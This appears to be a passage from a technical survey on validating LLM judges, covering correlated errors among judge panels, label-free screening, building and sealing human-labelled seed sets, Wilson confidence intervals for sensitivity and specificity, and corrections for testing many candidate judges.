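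The best single judge also matched or beat the panel in every collection, but an evaluator without labels wouldn't know which judge that was. The nine judges averaged 67.5% in the first collection, so the panel was still a better choice there than a judge picked at random.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three collections and found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The panel reproduced the division of opinion among the 100 people as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people drawn at random would. Li, Yu and Li estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than about four people.

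These figures may overstate the problem, because people often disagreed about the items. Kohli drew a third of the items from the most contested part of each collection, so some of the shared "errors" are probably reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

The product descriptions in SynthAVE leave less room for interpretation. Judges decided whether a text confirmed a stated value, such as the colour "Silver", contradicted it, or did neither. The 21 judges were seven models with three prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges with the same model and 0.34 between judges with different models, so rewording the prompt added less new evidence than changing the model.

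Even so, the SynthAVE panel was right on 95.0% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge, so combining judges can improve accuracy even when their errors are correlated. The 95.0% is somewhat inflated, though, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the data generator's intended label as correct wherever the panel agreed with it, which was on 88.9% of products, and had humans check only a small sample of those labels.

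The reliability of unanimous verdicts also varied. In SynthAVE, an expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts and found no errors, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. In Kohli's first collection, the nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. An evaluator with a new task and no labels can't tell which of these results to expect.

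A judge can also share errors with the model it is grading. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, Llama scored 51% and the small Qwen model only 41%. After controlling for accuracy, the study found that all nine judges still favoured models similar to themselves. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend has continued since early 2025, the independence assumption is even less safe with today's judges.

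Researchers needed the correct answers to measure all these correlations. Without those answers, an evaluator can see how often judges agree but not how often they are wrong together.

### Entrance exams with and without people

Instead of looking at agreement, an evaluator can test whether a candidate behaves as a good judge should. PRE, a system that Chu and colleagues published in 2024, gave candidates an exam in which their verdicts had to match human annotations. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-PRE*, replaced the annotations with three automatic tests:

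- For consistency, the judge compares two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. It should prefer the same answer both times.
- For pertinence, the judge compares a plain but relevant answer with a well-written answer to a slightly different question, for example one about fantasy baseball apps instead of fantasy football platforms. It should prefer the relevant answer.
- For self-confidence, the judge compares answers from two very unequal models and answers from two similar ones. It should be more confident about the unequal pair.

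Chen and colleagues gave seven candidates both exams, combined the verdicts of those that passed, and compared the results with human preferences on three tasks.

| Task | No exam | Human-annotated exam | Automatic exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.0% | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Open-ended questions | 75.4% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| Dialogue | 74.1% | 80.9% | 81.6% |

The automatic exam did at least as well as the human one and cost less than $1, compared with about $115. But the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of judges. On the dialogue task both exams admitted the same three candidates, so the difference there must come from how each system weighted their verdicts.

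A judge can also pass the consistency test without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer. The pass marks for consistency and pertinence are the candidates' average scores, so some candidates will usually pass each test even if the whole group is poor. The self-confidence test requires knowing beforehand which models write much better answers than others, and somebody had to establish that by other means. The seven candidates, of which GPT-4 was the most capable, are now old. A group of current models might all pass easily and still differ in accuracy.

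### Planted defects

An evaluator can also create outputs with known correct verdicts by taking outputs assumed to be good and damaging some of them in a specific way. Checking whether the judge fails the damaged outputs and passes the rest gives estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) used language models to degrade real texts and ranked automatic quality measures by how well they handled the degraded texts. For question answering in several languages, this ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking from human judgements. This is good evidence that planted defects can help an evaluator choose between judges, but a correct ranking doesn't show that the estimated error rates are right.

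The damage may not have the intended effect. In SynthAVE, a model wrote 2,240 product descriptions that were supposed to contradict a stated value, but only 79.3% did, according to the final labels. A perfect judge tested against the intended labels would therefore seem to miss about a fifth of the planted errors.

Planted defects may also be easier to notice than natural ones. A model that damages a text on request changes something it recognises as important. In contrast, the evaluated model often doesn't recognise its own natural mistakes, and a similar judge may not recognise them either. Jain and colleagues found that 14 judges all missed the same faults in more than a quarter of the invalid feedback that models had produced naturally. A judge could catch every planted defect and still miss faults like these.

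### Two direct tests against human labels

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether making judges agree more with each other also brings their judgments closer to people's. They used five current judges from three providers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. An editor model split each set of grading instructions into separate criteria and rewrote the ones on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of criteria, chosen at random from the rest, in the same way. Han and Kim used human labels only to assess the outcome.

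On SummEval, the collection of human-rated news summaries, the edits raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092) on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for chance agreement. The control edits produced almost none of this gain. The judges' correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). That interval includes both a small improvement and a small decline, but an evaluator who tracked only agreement among the judges would have reported a clear success. On two other collections, one of medical conversations and one of general dialogue, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with human ratings improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

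A likely explanation is that the edits led the judges to interpret the instructions the same way, though not necessarily as the experts had. Clearer instructions can still be useful, but greater agreement among the judges doesn't show that their new interpretation is right.

Beyond Consensus compared a panel of judges with a correction based on human labels. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity).

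Jain and colleagues measured how far each method's estimate of a model's pass rate was from the human figure, and reported the largest error.

| Method | Human labels used | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, original data | None | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | None | 4.8 |
| Fail if at least 4 of 14 judges fail it | To choose the threshold of 4 | 2.8 |
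| Statistical correction | None | 15.8 |
| Statistical correction | Feedback from five models | 1.2 |

The correction estimates each model's pass rate and each judge's error rates from the percentage of feedback that each judge passes. Without labels, this problem has no unique solution, because a judge that passes 95% of the feedback may be lenient or the feedback may be excellent. The 15.8-point error therefore reflects this ambiguity as well as any errors the judges share. Dawid and Skene's method might have done better because it uses the verdicts on individual outputs.

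With even one labelled model, the correction was about as accurate as the best panel. The advantage of the five-model version over the panel is less certain than it looks in the table. When five of the six labelled models were used for calibration, only one was left for testing each time, and the error on one model is usually smaller than the worst error among six. The six models were also very similar, with human pass rates between 86.5% and 95.4%. Guessing that the sixth model matched the average of the other five, without using the judges, would have been wrong by about 2.3 points on average. Using the judges roughly halved that error, but much of the accuracy came from the human labels. There were many of these, covering between about 870 and 1,230 pieces of feedback for each model.

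### Screening judges before people label anything

If each output has a single correct verdict, then whenever two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 34% of outputs, their error rates must add up to at least 34%. A judge that reverses its verdict on 20% of outputs when it sees them again must have an error rate of at least 10%, averaged over the two passes. An evaluator can calculate these minimums without human labels and reject a judge whose error rate must be too high, but agreement doesn't prove that a judge is right.

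DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, set out a series of such checks and tried them on five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared the three judges run on local computers with the two commercial ones, and tested whether judges favoured their own model family. The checks showed that some of the coach's answers had been cut off, and that one commercial judge flagged invented facts in the coach's answers where no other judge did.

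Some of these checks give clearer grounds for rejecting a judge than others. A judge that gives every output the same score is useless, whatever the correct scores are. But a judge that differs from the commercial ones may be better than they are, and the only judge that reported invented facts might have been right. DeShong and colleagues therefore propose a final stage, not yet carried out, in which experts grade the answers independently.

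Researchers can also wrongly reject a judge because of a technical problem. Han and Kim replaced one of their planned judges, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because it kept returning answers in the wrong format. They later found that the provider's batch system hadn't been enforcing the format.

Label-free methods can also help people choose which items to check. In SynthAVE, an expert reviewed the 1,416 products on which the panel contradicted the intended label, instead of all 12,726. An expert also checked a sample of 400 from the remaining 11,310 and overturned 12 of the panel's verdicts. From that sample, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 97.9% of the final labels are correct. Without this sample, they could not have estimated how many errors the panel and the data generator shared.

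## Building the human-labelled seed set

Even researchers who qualified judges without human labels needed some to check whether their methods had worked. To build a set of these labels, an evaluator has to state the criterion, draw the items, choose the labellers, collect the labels, deal with disagreements and keep part of the set unseen until the final test. A mistake at any step can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

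*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of building judges that grade chatbots' answers about politics and current events for source quality, factual accuracy and political neutrality. The general method comes from *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). Both papers are accounts by Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of its own work.

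### Stating the criterion

Forum AI began by interviewing senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders. The interviewers showed them real AI answers and asked for the reasons behind their verdicts, because experts find it hard to state their principles in the abstract. A small group then turned the recurring reasons into written standards. Under the standards for sources, the labeller must assign each source to one of six types (scholarly, journalistic, commercial and so on) and mark whether it is a state-controlled outlet. Russia's RT counts as state-controlled, but the BBC doesn't, because it is editorially independent.

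A vague criterion leads judges and labellers to answer different questions, as happened with SummEval's fluency ratings. An evaluator can detect this problem early by having two people independently label the same trial items. When Forum AI did this, agreement on source type, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.74 under the first guidelines to 0.82 after revision. Forum AI aims for at least 0.67.

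Clear wording doesn't always produce enough agreement. For factual claims, the rule was to answer "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted the claim, and "true" in ambiguous cases, yet experts reached an alpha of only 0.39 on the final test items. They mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the rule. For example, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supported "most" in the claim that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure.

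Another approach is to split the criterion into smaller questions. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool with which an expert lists the pieces of information an answer must contain, should contain or should avoid. For a question about Mexico's avocado industry, one piece is how rising demand has contributed to crime. The judge only has to check whether each piece is present. If people disagree with the judge, they can see exactly where, which is much harder with a single mark for overall quality. The judge can still misread an answer, so people need to label some of these checks too.

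### Criteria that change during labelling

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes criteria drift, the tendency to revise criteria while grading. In the study, nine practitioners graded outputs with an assistant that suggested criteria. They needed criteria to grade, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, so they could hardly have written them all down in advance.

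The revised criterion may well be better, but leaving the early labels unchanged makes the seed set inconsistent. Suppose 20 of 200 database queries share a small fault, and ten of them are in the first 100. The labeller passes those ten, then decides the fault matters and fails the other ten. Any judge that treats the fault consistently will disagree with ten of the labels, so even a judge that applies the final criterion perfectly can't get above 95% agreement. If the first 100 queries also came from one model and the rest from another, the labeller's change of mind would look like a difference in quality between the models.

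An evaluator can reduce these errors by letting the criterion change during a practice batch, then keeping it fixed, relabelling anything labelled before it was fixed, and shuffling the order of the items. Having labellers label a few early items again near the end shows how much their standards have changed.

Forum AI allowed its standards to change while experts were testing them, but once it had settled the labelling protocol, engineers could change only the judge. This stops them from improving a judge's results by redefining the labels. However, a new kind of fault may fall outside the standards until somebody revises them.

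Dietz tries to get experts to revise their criteria earlier. While an expert is wording a criterion, the tool shows which passages in the models' answers would match it, so the expert can see if it is too broad or too narrow. No user study has yet shown whether this reduces drift. Experts might also start wording criteria to suit what the matching model can find.

### Drawing the items

The seed set should contain the kinds of outputs the judge will grade. About 48% of the 3,135 prompts in NewsBench came from forums, social media and similar sources and kept their original phrasing. Experts wrote another 24% to probe rare failures, and the remaining 28% were synthetic. Forum AI collected answers to such prompts from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families. Forum AI could have missed errors its judges make on confused questions if it had used only polished ones, and it would have learned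 little about the other three families if it had collected answers from only one.

Random sampling within each source of prompts keeps the evaluator from picking interesting or easy cases. The main exception is rare failures, which evaluators often oversample. Forum AI, for example, raised the share of unsupported claims in its factuality test to 20%.

### Labelling only what a judge has flagged

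Having people check only the outputs that a judge failed saves labelling time, but it can't show how many bad outputs the judge missed. Judge A, the made-up judge from the first section, failed 80 of the 200 outputs it judged. People who checked those 80 would find 70 bad outputs and ten false alarms, and would correctly report that 88% of its fails were justified. They would never see the 120 outputs that it passed, 30 of which were bad, and they would report the same 88% if none of those 120 were bad or if all of them were. They also couldn't calculate sensitivity or specificity, because each needs a count from the outputs that the judge passed.

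In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had AI agents handle customer-service requests and data-analysis tasks, and had judges examine the agents' work step by step, flag errors and explain them. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then decided whether each flag was right. Even though they only had to check flags, they needed about 20 minutes for each customer-service run and 30 for each data-analysis run. They reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged something, because in the others they would have had to look for errors themselves. Pisupati and colleagues say that this design favours precision over recall.

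People agreed with the location of about 88% of the strongest judge's flags, so roughly one flag in eight was a false alarm. They agreed with the reasoning in about 65%. The number of errors the judge missed is unknown. More capable judges, and judges set to reason for longer, did better on these measures, but they may have become more cautious as well as more accurate. A judge that flagged only the most blatant errors could score close to 100%. Where several judges graded the same run, a correct flag from one can reveal an error another missed, but errors that every judge missed stay hidden.

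The dataset's 225 runs are still useful for its stated purposes, such as training models to filter out bad critiques. To qualify a judge, people would also have to label a random sample of the outputs it passed. For Judge A, they could label all 80 fails and a third of the 120 passes. They would expect to find ten bad outputs among those 40 passes. Multiplying by three gives an estimate of 30 bad outputs among all 120 passes, and so the correct specificity of 0.70. This estimate is less precise than one from labelling everything, because each sampled pass stands for three.

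### Choosing the labellers

At Forum AI, senior practitioners define the standards and settle disputes, while specialists, such as an investigative journalist who has covered one subject for decades, do most of the labelling. For the final test of source quality, Forum AI used specialists who had not helped write the standards. People who wrote a standard may agree with each other because they share assumptions they never wrote down, and a judge given only the written standard would then seem worse than it is.

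The choice of labellers also affects what the labels mean. A panel drawn from one political camp might label its own views as neutral, so Forum AI recruits people with different political and professional backgrounds and gives candidates practice cases first. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different, equally qualified panel might produce materially different labels, but they haven't yet tested this.

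Goldfarb and colleagues report a comparison meant to show the value of expertise. A judge built with the experts' guidance identified bad sources with a kappa of 0.79, while two AI coding agents that wrote their own grading rules reached only 0.03 and 0.30. They conclude that a capable model can't make up for missing expert guidance. But the experts' categories also defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents received only a minimal description of the task and no expert labels. The comparison shows that a judge needs to be told the standard it will be tested on, but not that this panel's standard is better than another.

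### Labelling before seeing the judge's verdict

Showing labellers the automated judge's verdict first saves time, but it can pull their own labels towards that verdict, an effect called anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, which Dietz cites, people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong assessments from a supposed AI system made them less accurate, and the effect was larger when they saw the assessment before making their own judgment rather than after.

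A small amount of anchoring can change a judge's measured results considerably. People working independently disagreed with Judge A on 40 of 200 outputs. If they had seen its verdicts first and deferred to it on half of those 40, agreement would have risen from 80% to 90%, and discrimination from 0.60 to 0.79, with no change in the judge. The University of New Hampshire page also points out that teams often add people's corrections to the judge's instructions as examples, so the judge's own mistakes can be fed back to it as human-labelled examples.

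Labelling independently is harder, particularly when people have to give one score to a long answer. Dietz's tool lets a model help, but doesn't allow it to suggest an answer or propose what matters. The expert first highlights a passage or writes a note, and the model then turns it into a clearly worded question.

In *Counsel*, the labellers saw each judge's critique beside the agent's work, so the 88% may be too high. Their good agreement with one another (an alpha of 0.78) doesn't rule this out, because they all read the same critiques.

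*NewsBench* has a similar weakness. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. Such a review can only improve the judge's record, and they report no matching review of claims that the judge accepted and the experts rejected. If the fact-checker knew the judge's verdicts, anchoring may also have favoured the judge. A fairer review would mix in claims from the other groups and hide all earlier verdicts.

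### Dividing a budget between items and labellers

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 labels could collect one label for each of 1,000 items, or labels from ten people for each of 100 items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated this choice. The study fitted a simulator to real human ratings and generated two artificial models, one that answered as people did and one that did the same with some random noise added. It then looked for the smallest budget that could reliably show the first model to be better.

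The answer depended on the measure they used to compare the models with people. Accuracy measures how often the model's most common answer to an item matches the people's most common answer. Total variation compares the full spread of answers, so it distinguishes a 51–49 split from a 90–10 one. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget at one level of noise, and the number of ratings per item that worked best.

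| Collection | Accuracy: total ratings (per item) | Total variation: total ratings (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, 5 possible labels | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 possible labels | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

In four of the five collections, accuracy worked best with one or two ratings per item. With many ratings per item, the majority answer hides the noise in the worse model, so the two models look more alike. The same budget also covers fewer items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found, using real ratings, that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

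The right-hand column needs more caution. A budget of 1,000 with 120 ratings per item covers only eight items, and the last row covers one. So few items can be enough in the simulation because the noise affects every item in the same way, so any item can expose the worse model. Real judges fail on particular kinds of output, and a seed set of eight items would miss most of them. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the people did, whereas a judge usually gives one. Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their results against newly collected data.

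Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the work as showing that one to five raters per item are often too few. That finding matters to evaluators who want to capture the range of opinion. For comparisons with a majority vote, Korn and Welty too recommend more items. An evaluator testing a pass/fail judge should therefore spend most of the budget on new items, and collect several labels on a random sample of them to measure how often people disagree.

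The number of labellers also matters. If one strict person labels 50 items, all 50 labels lean the same way. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this in the toxic comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20. The smallest number of ratings sufficient for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Evaluators should spread items across labellers where they can, and record who labelled what.

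### Items with more than one reasonable label

Some disagreements between labellers have no right answer. A comment may be toxic if read as abuse and harmless if read as satire, and a careful labeller may find both readings reasonable. If the form allows only one answer, the labeller picks one, and the recorded label looks the same as one the labeller was sure of.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose letting labellers select every verdict they consider reasonable. Suppose that 40% of people choose "toxic" when they have to pick one answer, and that 30% of the others would have accepted "toxic" as well. The share who find "toxic" reasonable is then

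0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.58

A website that removes comments if at least half of people find "toxic" a reasonable label should remove this one, although the forced choices suggest keeping it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the 30% can't be calculated from the forced choices unless the instructions say which answer to choose when both fit.

Judges also differ in how they handle such cases. When three models rated the fluency of news summaries, the equivalent of the 30% figure ranged from about 10% to 53%. A judge and a labeller can therefore find the same verdicts reasonable and still disagree when each has to pick one.

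Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models, now old, as judges on 11 rating tasks. For each of several measures of agreement with people, they chose the judge that scored best, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a quality was. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when compared with forced-choice labels. Measured against sets of acceptable labels, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions to keep or remove content matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's did. This was among the worst cases, and on one of the language-inference tasks the judge chosen with a forced-choice measure was still the best.

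Guerdan and colleagues, however, had only people's forced choices, so they calculated the human sets of acceptable labels by assuming a range of values for the missing percentage, based on what they had measured in the judges. The 30% loss shows what could happen if people vary as much as models do, but how often it happens in practice is unknown.

Their preferred remedy is to add a "maybe" option or a rule for unclear cases. Otherwise, labellers can mark every reasonable verdict, which takes more effort per item. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of answer for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete information.

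Forum AI instead gives each item a single final label. When the specialists disagree, a senior expert decides, or a larger group votes if the disagreement is substantial. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that this hides ambiguity that may matter, and plan to record it in future. Keeping the original labels alongside the final one requires no extra labelling. It lets the evaluator calculate a judge's error rates with and without the contested items, and see whether most of its errors are on questions that also divided the experts.

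### Sealing part of the set

Engineers improve a judge by testing it on labelled items and revising its instructions, so its score on those items overstates its accuracy. Suppose they try 20 versions of the instructions, each of which would judge 80% of all outputs correctly. On a test of 100 items, luck typically moves each score about four points up or down. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87%, and the engineers will wrongly conclude that the judge has improved.

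The evaluator needs to set aside some labelled items before tuning starts and use them only for the final test. None of them should appear as examples in the judge's instructions. Related items should all go in either the tuning set or the test set. Ten claims from the same chatbot answer, for example, are likely to share a topic and a style, so splitting them would let the engineers tune the judge on items similar to those in the test. If the engineers revise the judge after seeing the final score, they need new labelled items to test it again.

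Forum AI tuned its source-quality judge on about 230 labelled items and tested it on about 150 new ones. It keeps its test prompts secret so that AI developers can't train their models on them. The full rules for judging neutrality are also proprietary, so outsiders can't relabel the items to check the results.

Wilde and colleagues report each judge's average recall over the possible verdicts. For a two-way verdict, this is balanced accuracy, so discrimination is twice this figure, minus 1.

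| Question | Agreement among experts (alpha) | Judge's discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Is the outlet state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Is the claim supported? | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The judge did worst on the question the experts disagreed on most. It may have misread the evidence, or been as strict as the strictest expert, whose verdicts the senior expert sometimes overruled.

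## Testing a judge against the seed set

An evaluator deciding whether to use a judge has to compare its results on the sealed part of the seed set with the accuracy the task requires. The evaluator also has to allow for luck, which can easily make a weak judge look good on a hundred outputs.

### The procedure

1. Decide what the judge is for, and work out the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would be acceptable.
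2. Decide how many labels the final test needs, and seal that part of the seed set.
3. Tune candidate judges on the rest and choose one, fixing its model, instructions and pass mark.
4. Run the chosen judge once on the sealed part and fill in the two-by-two table.
5. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity and another for specificity.
6. Qualify the judge if the lower ends of both intervals meet the requirements. Reject it if the upper end of either interval falls short. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the judge stays unqualified.

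Suppose a company wants Judge A to check a customer-service chatbot's answers and send the ones it fails to staff. About 100 of every 1,000 answers are bad. The company can tolerate 35 of them reaching customers, so the judge must catch at least 65, which is a specificity of 0.65. Staff have time to review at most 180 of the 900 good answers, so the judge must pass at least 720, which is a sensitivity of 0.80.

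Treat the 200 outputs in Judge A's table, 100 good and 100 bad, as the sealed part. Its measured sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70 both exceed the requirements. But a different 200 outputs would have given different rates. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. For a measured rate *p* on *n* outputs,

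interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new outputs, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Judge A's interval for sensitivity is 0.83 to 0.94, which is entirely above 0.80. Its interval for specificity is 0.60 to 0.78. The requirement of 0.65 lies inside that range, so the company doesn't yet know whether Judge A is good enough.

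### Why the lower end has to meet the requirement

A worse judge, with a true specificity of 0.60, would let 40 bad answers per 1,000 reach customers. It has about an 18% chance of catching at least 65 of 100 bad outputs, which would be enough to qualify it if the company looked only at the measured rate. If the company instead required the lower end of the interval to reach 0.65, the judge would have to catch at least 75 of the 100, and its chance of doing that is only about one in a thousand.

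The stricter rule also rejects some good judges. A judge with a true specificity of 0.75 would pass only about 55% of the time, and one with 0.80 about 91% of the time. Whether the stricter rule is worth using depends on which mistake is worse. If the company wrongly rejects a judge, it pays for more labelling or tries another judge. If it wrongly qualifies one, customers get more bad answers than planned, and nobody notices because the judge was supposed to catch them.

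### How many labels a test needs

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many.

| | Measured rate | 95% interval, 100 labels | 95% interval, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.83–0.94 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.65–0.74 |

Each rate needs its own 400 labels, so the sealed part would grow from 200 outputs to 800. If Judge A still caught 70% of the bad outputs, the lower end would be 0.653 and the judge would just qualify, but its measured rate could easily be slightly lower the second time. If its true specificity is 0.70, it has only slightly better than an even chance of qualifying with 400 bad outputs, and needs about 700 for an 80% chance. In this example sensitivity is well above the required level, so the company should use its extra labels on bad outputs.

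The evaluator should choose the number of labels before the test. Adding 50 labels at a time until the judge qualifies gives it many chances to qualify by chance. The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent, so it understates the uncertainty if the sealed part contains related items, such as several claims from one chatbot answer.

### Thresholds in use

Published advice on the size of a seed set varies, partly because people use the set for different things. hamel.dev recommends starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. This is a sensible way to learn how a system fails, but 30 examples give only a rough measure of a judge. If 15 of them are bad and the judge catches every one, the lower end of the confidence interval for specificity is only 0.80.

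*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal protocol. An Italian consulting firm uses AGO to help decide whether its clients should release new versions of chatbots that answer from a company's documents. For each new subject area, the protocol requires at least 30 labelled cases for a first check and at least 100 before a judge's scores can support a decision. The rarer verdict must make up at least 30% of the cases. Two people label each case independently, and their level of agreement is taken as the upper limit on what to expect from the judge.

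AGO doesn't let a judge block a release until its confidence intervals have a high enough lower end and a small enough width. Until then, a failing score only sends the case to a person. The firm can set both thresholds to suit the client, and this matters more than the count of 100. With 100 cases and a 30% minority, only 30 cases may carry the rarer verdict. A judge that gets 21 of them right has a measured rate of 0.70 and an interval of 0.52 to 0.83. In the smallest permitted set, which has 30 cases, only nine may carry the rarer verdict, and even a judge that gets all nine right has a lower end of 0.70.

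Zeloni and colleagues tried the protocol on RAGBench, a public collection of chatbot answers. They compared two OpenAI models, both now old, on 300 validation items using a measure they had fixed beforehand, then ran each once on 1,200 test items. GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.78 (interval 0.76 to 0.81) at detecting answers the documents didn't support. GPT-4.1 nano reached 0.60, not far above chance, although all its verdicts were in the correct format. GPT-4o's AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 across subject areas, which supports testing a judge separately on each new task. The reference labels came from language models that researchers had calibrated against human labels, so these figures depend on that earlier calibration.

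None of these sources gives a minimum sensitivity or specificity that would suit every task, and there probably isn't one. The Honeycomb team reached 90% agreement but had not set that figure as a requirement beforehand. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of reporting guidelines for automated judges, argues that "good enough" depends on the task, and that moderate agreement may be acceptable if it matches the state of the art or suits the intended use. Suitability for the use is the better reason, because the best judge available might still let 60 bad answers through when the company can cope with only 35.

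### Trying many judges on the same labels

Besides inflating the winner's score, choosing the best of many versions on the same labels makes the qualification test much easier to pass by luck. Suppose a judge's true specificity is a hair below the requirement. The lower-end rule wrongly lets it through about 2.5% of the time. If an evaluator tests 20 such judges on the sealed part and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

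1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

Real candidates usually share many mistakes, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 2.5% unless their verdicts are identical.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing a judge on the tuning part and running only that judge on the sealed part. For evaluators who have no separate labels for choosing, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a permitted risk of 2.5% becomes 0.125% for each candidate, and a judge must catch 80 of 100 bad outputs instead of 75. The correction keeps the overall risk under control even when the candidates' errors are correlated, but it rejects more good judges. With either method, outsiders can't assess the result unless they know how many versions the evaluator tried. *LLJ Cards* asks evaluators to disclose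 every model, set of instructions and configuration they tested, along with the tuning results and their reason for stopping.

Anthropic researchers compared candidate judges this way for Bloom, an open-source tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Bloom generates scenarios, runs the model through them, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The researchers hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score them (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025, *Bloom*). Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75.

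The team finished the judge's instructions before labelling the 40 transcripts, so it didn't tune the judge on the test items. But it had revised those instructions in response to mistakes by these two Claude models, which Gupta and colleagues say probably explains part of the models' lead. The sample is also small, so a rough 95% interval for the 0.86 runs from 0.74 to 0.93. That score is probably a little too high, because Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 on the same transcripts.

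The seed set has only three or four transcripts per behaviour, too few to qualify the judge for any single behaviour. Bloom's main results also count the transcripts that score 7 or more, and a correlation can't show whether a judge gives those scores to the same transcripts as people do. Gupta and colleagues recognised this and also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most often on low and high scores, and the few large disagreements showed no consistent pattern.

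### Replacing a human labeller

So far the judge has had to meet a fixed requirement. But human labellers make mistakes too, and on a hard task none of them might meet it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with individual people instead. Their test is meant to show whether using the judge is a reasonable alternative to hiring another labeller. It needs at least three labellers and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

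1. Set one labeller aside.
2. On each item, work out what share of the remaining labellers gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside. Whoever has the higher share wins the item.
3. Count the share of items on which the judge won or tied, and the share on which the person won or tied.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, *ε*.
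5. Repeat this for every labeller, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the labellers.

Suppose the judge and two labellers passed an output, and a third labeller failed it. If we set the third labeller aside, the judge wins because it matches both of the others and the third labeller matches neither. If we set the first labeller aside, the judge ties with that labeller because they gave the same label.

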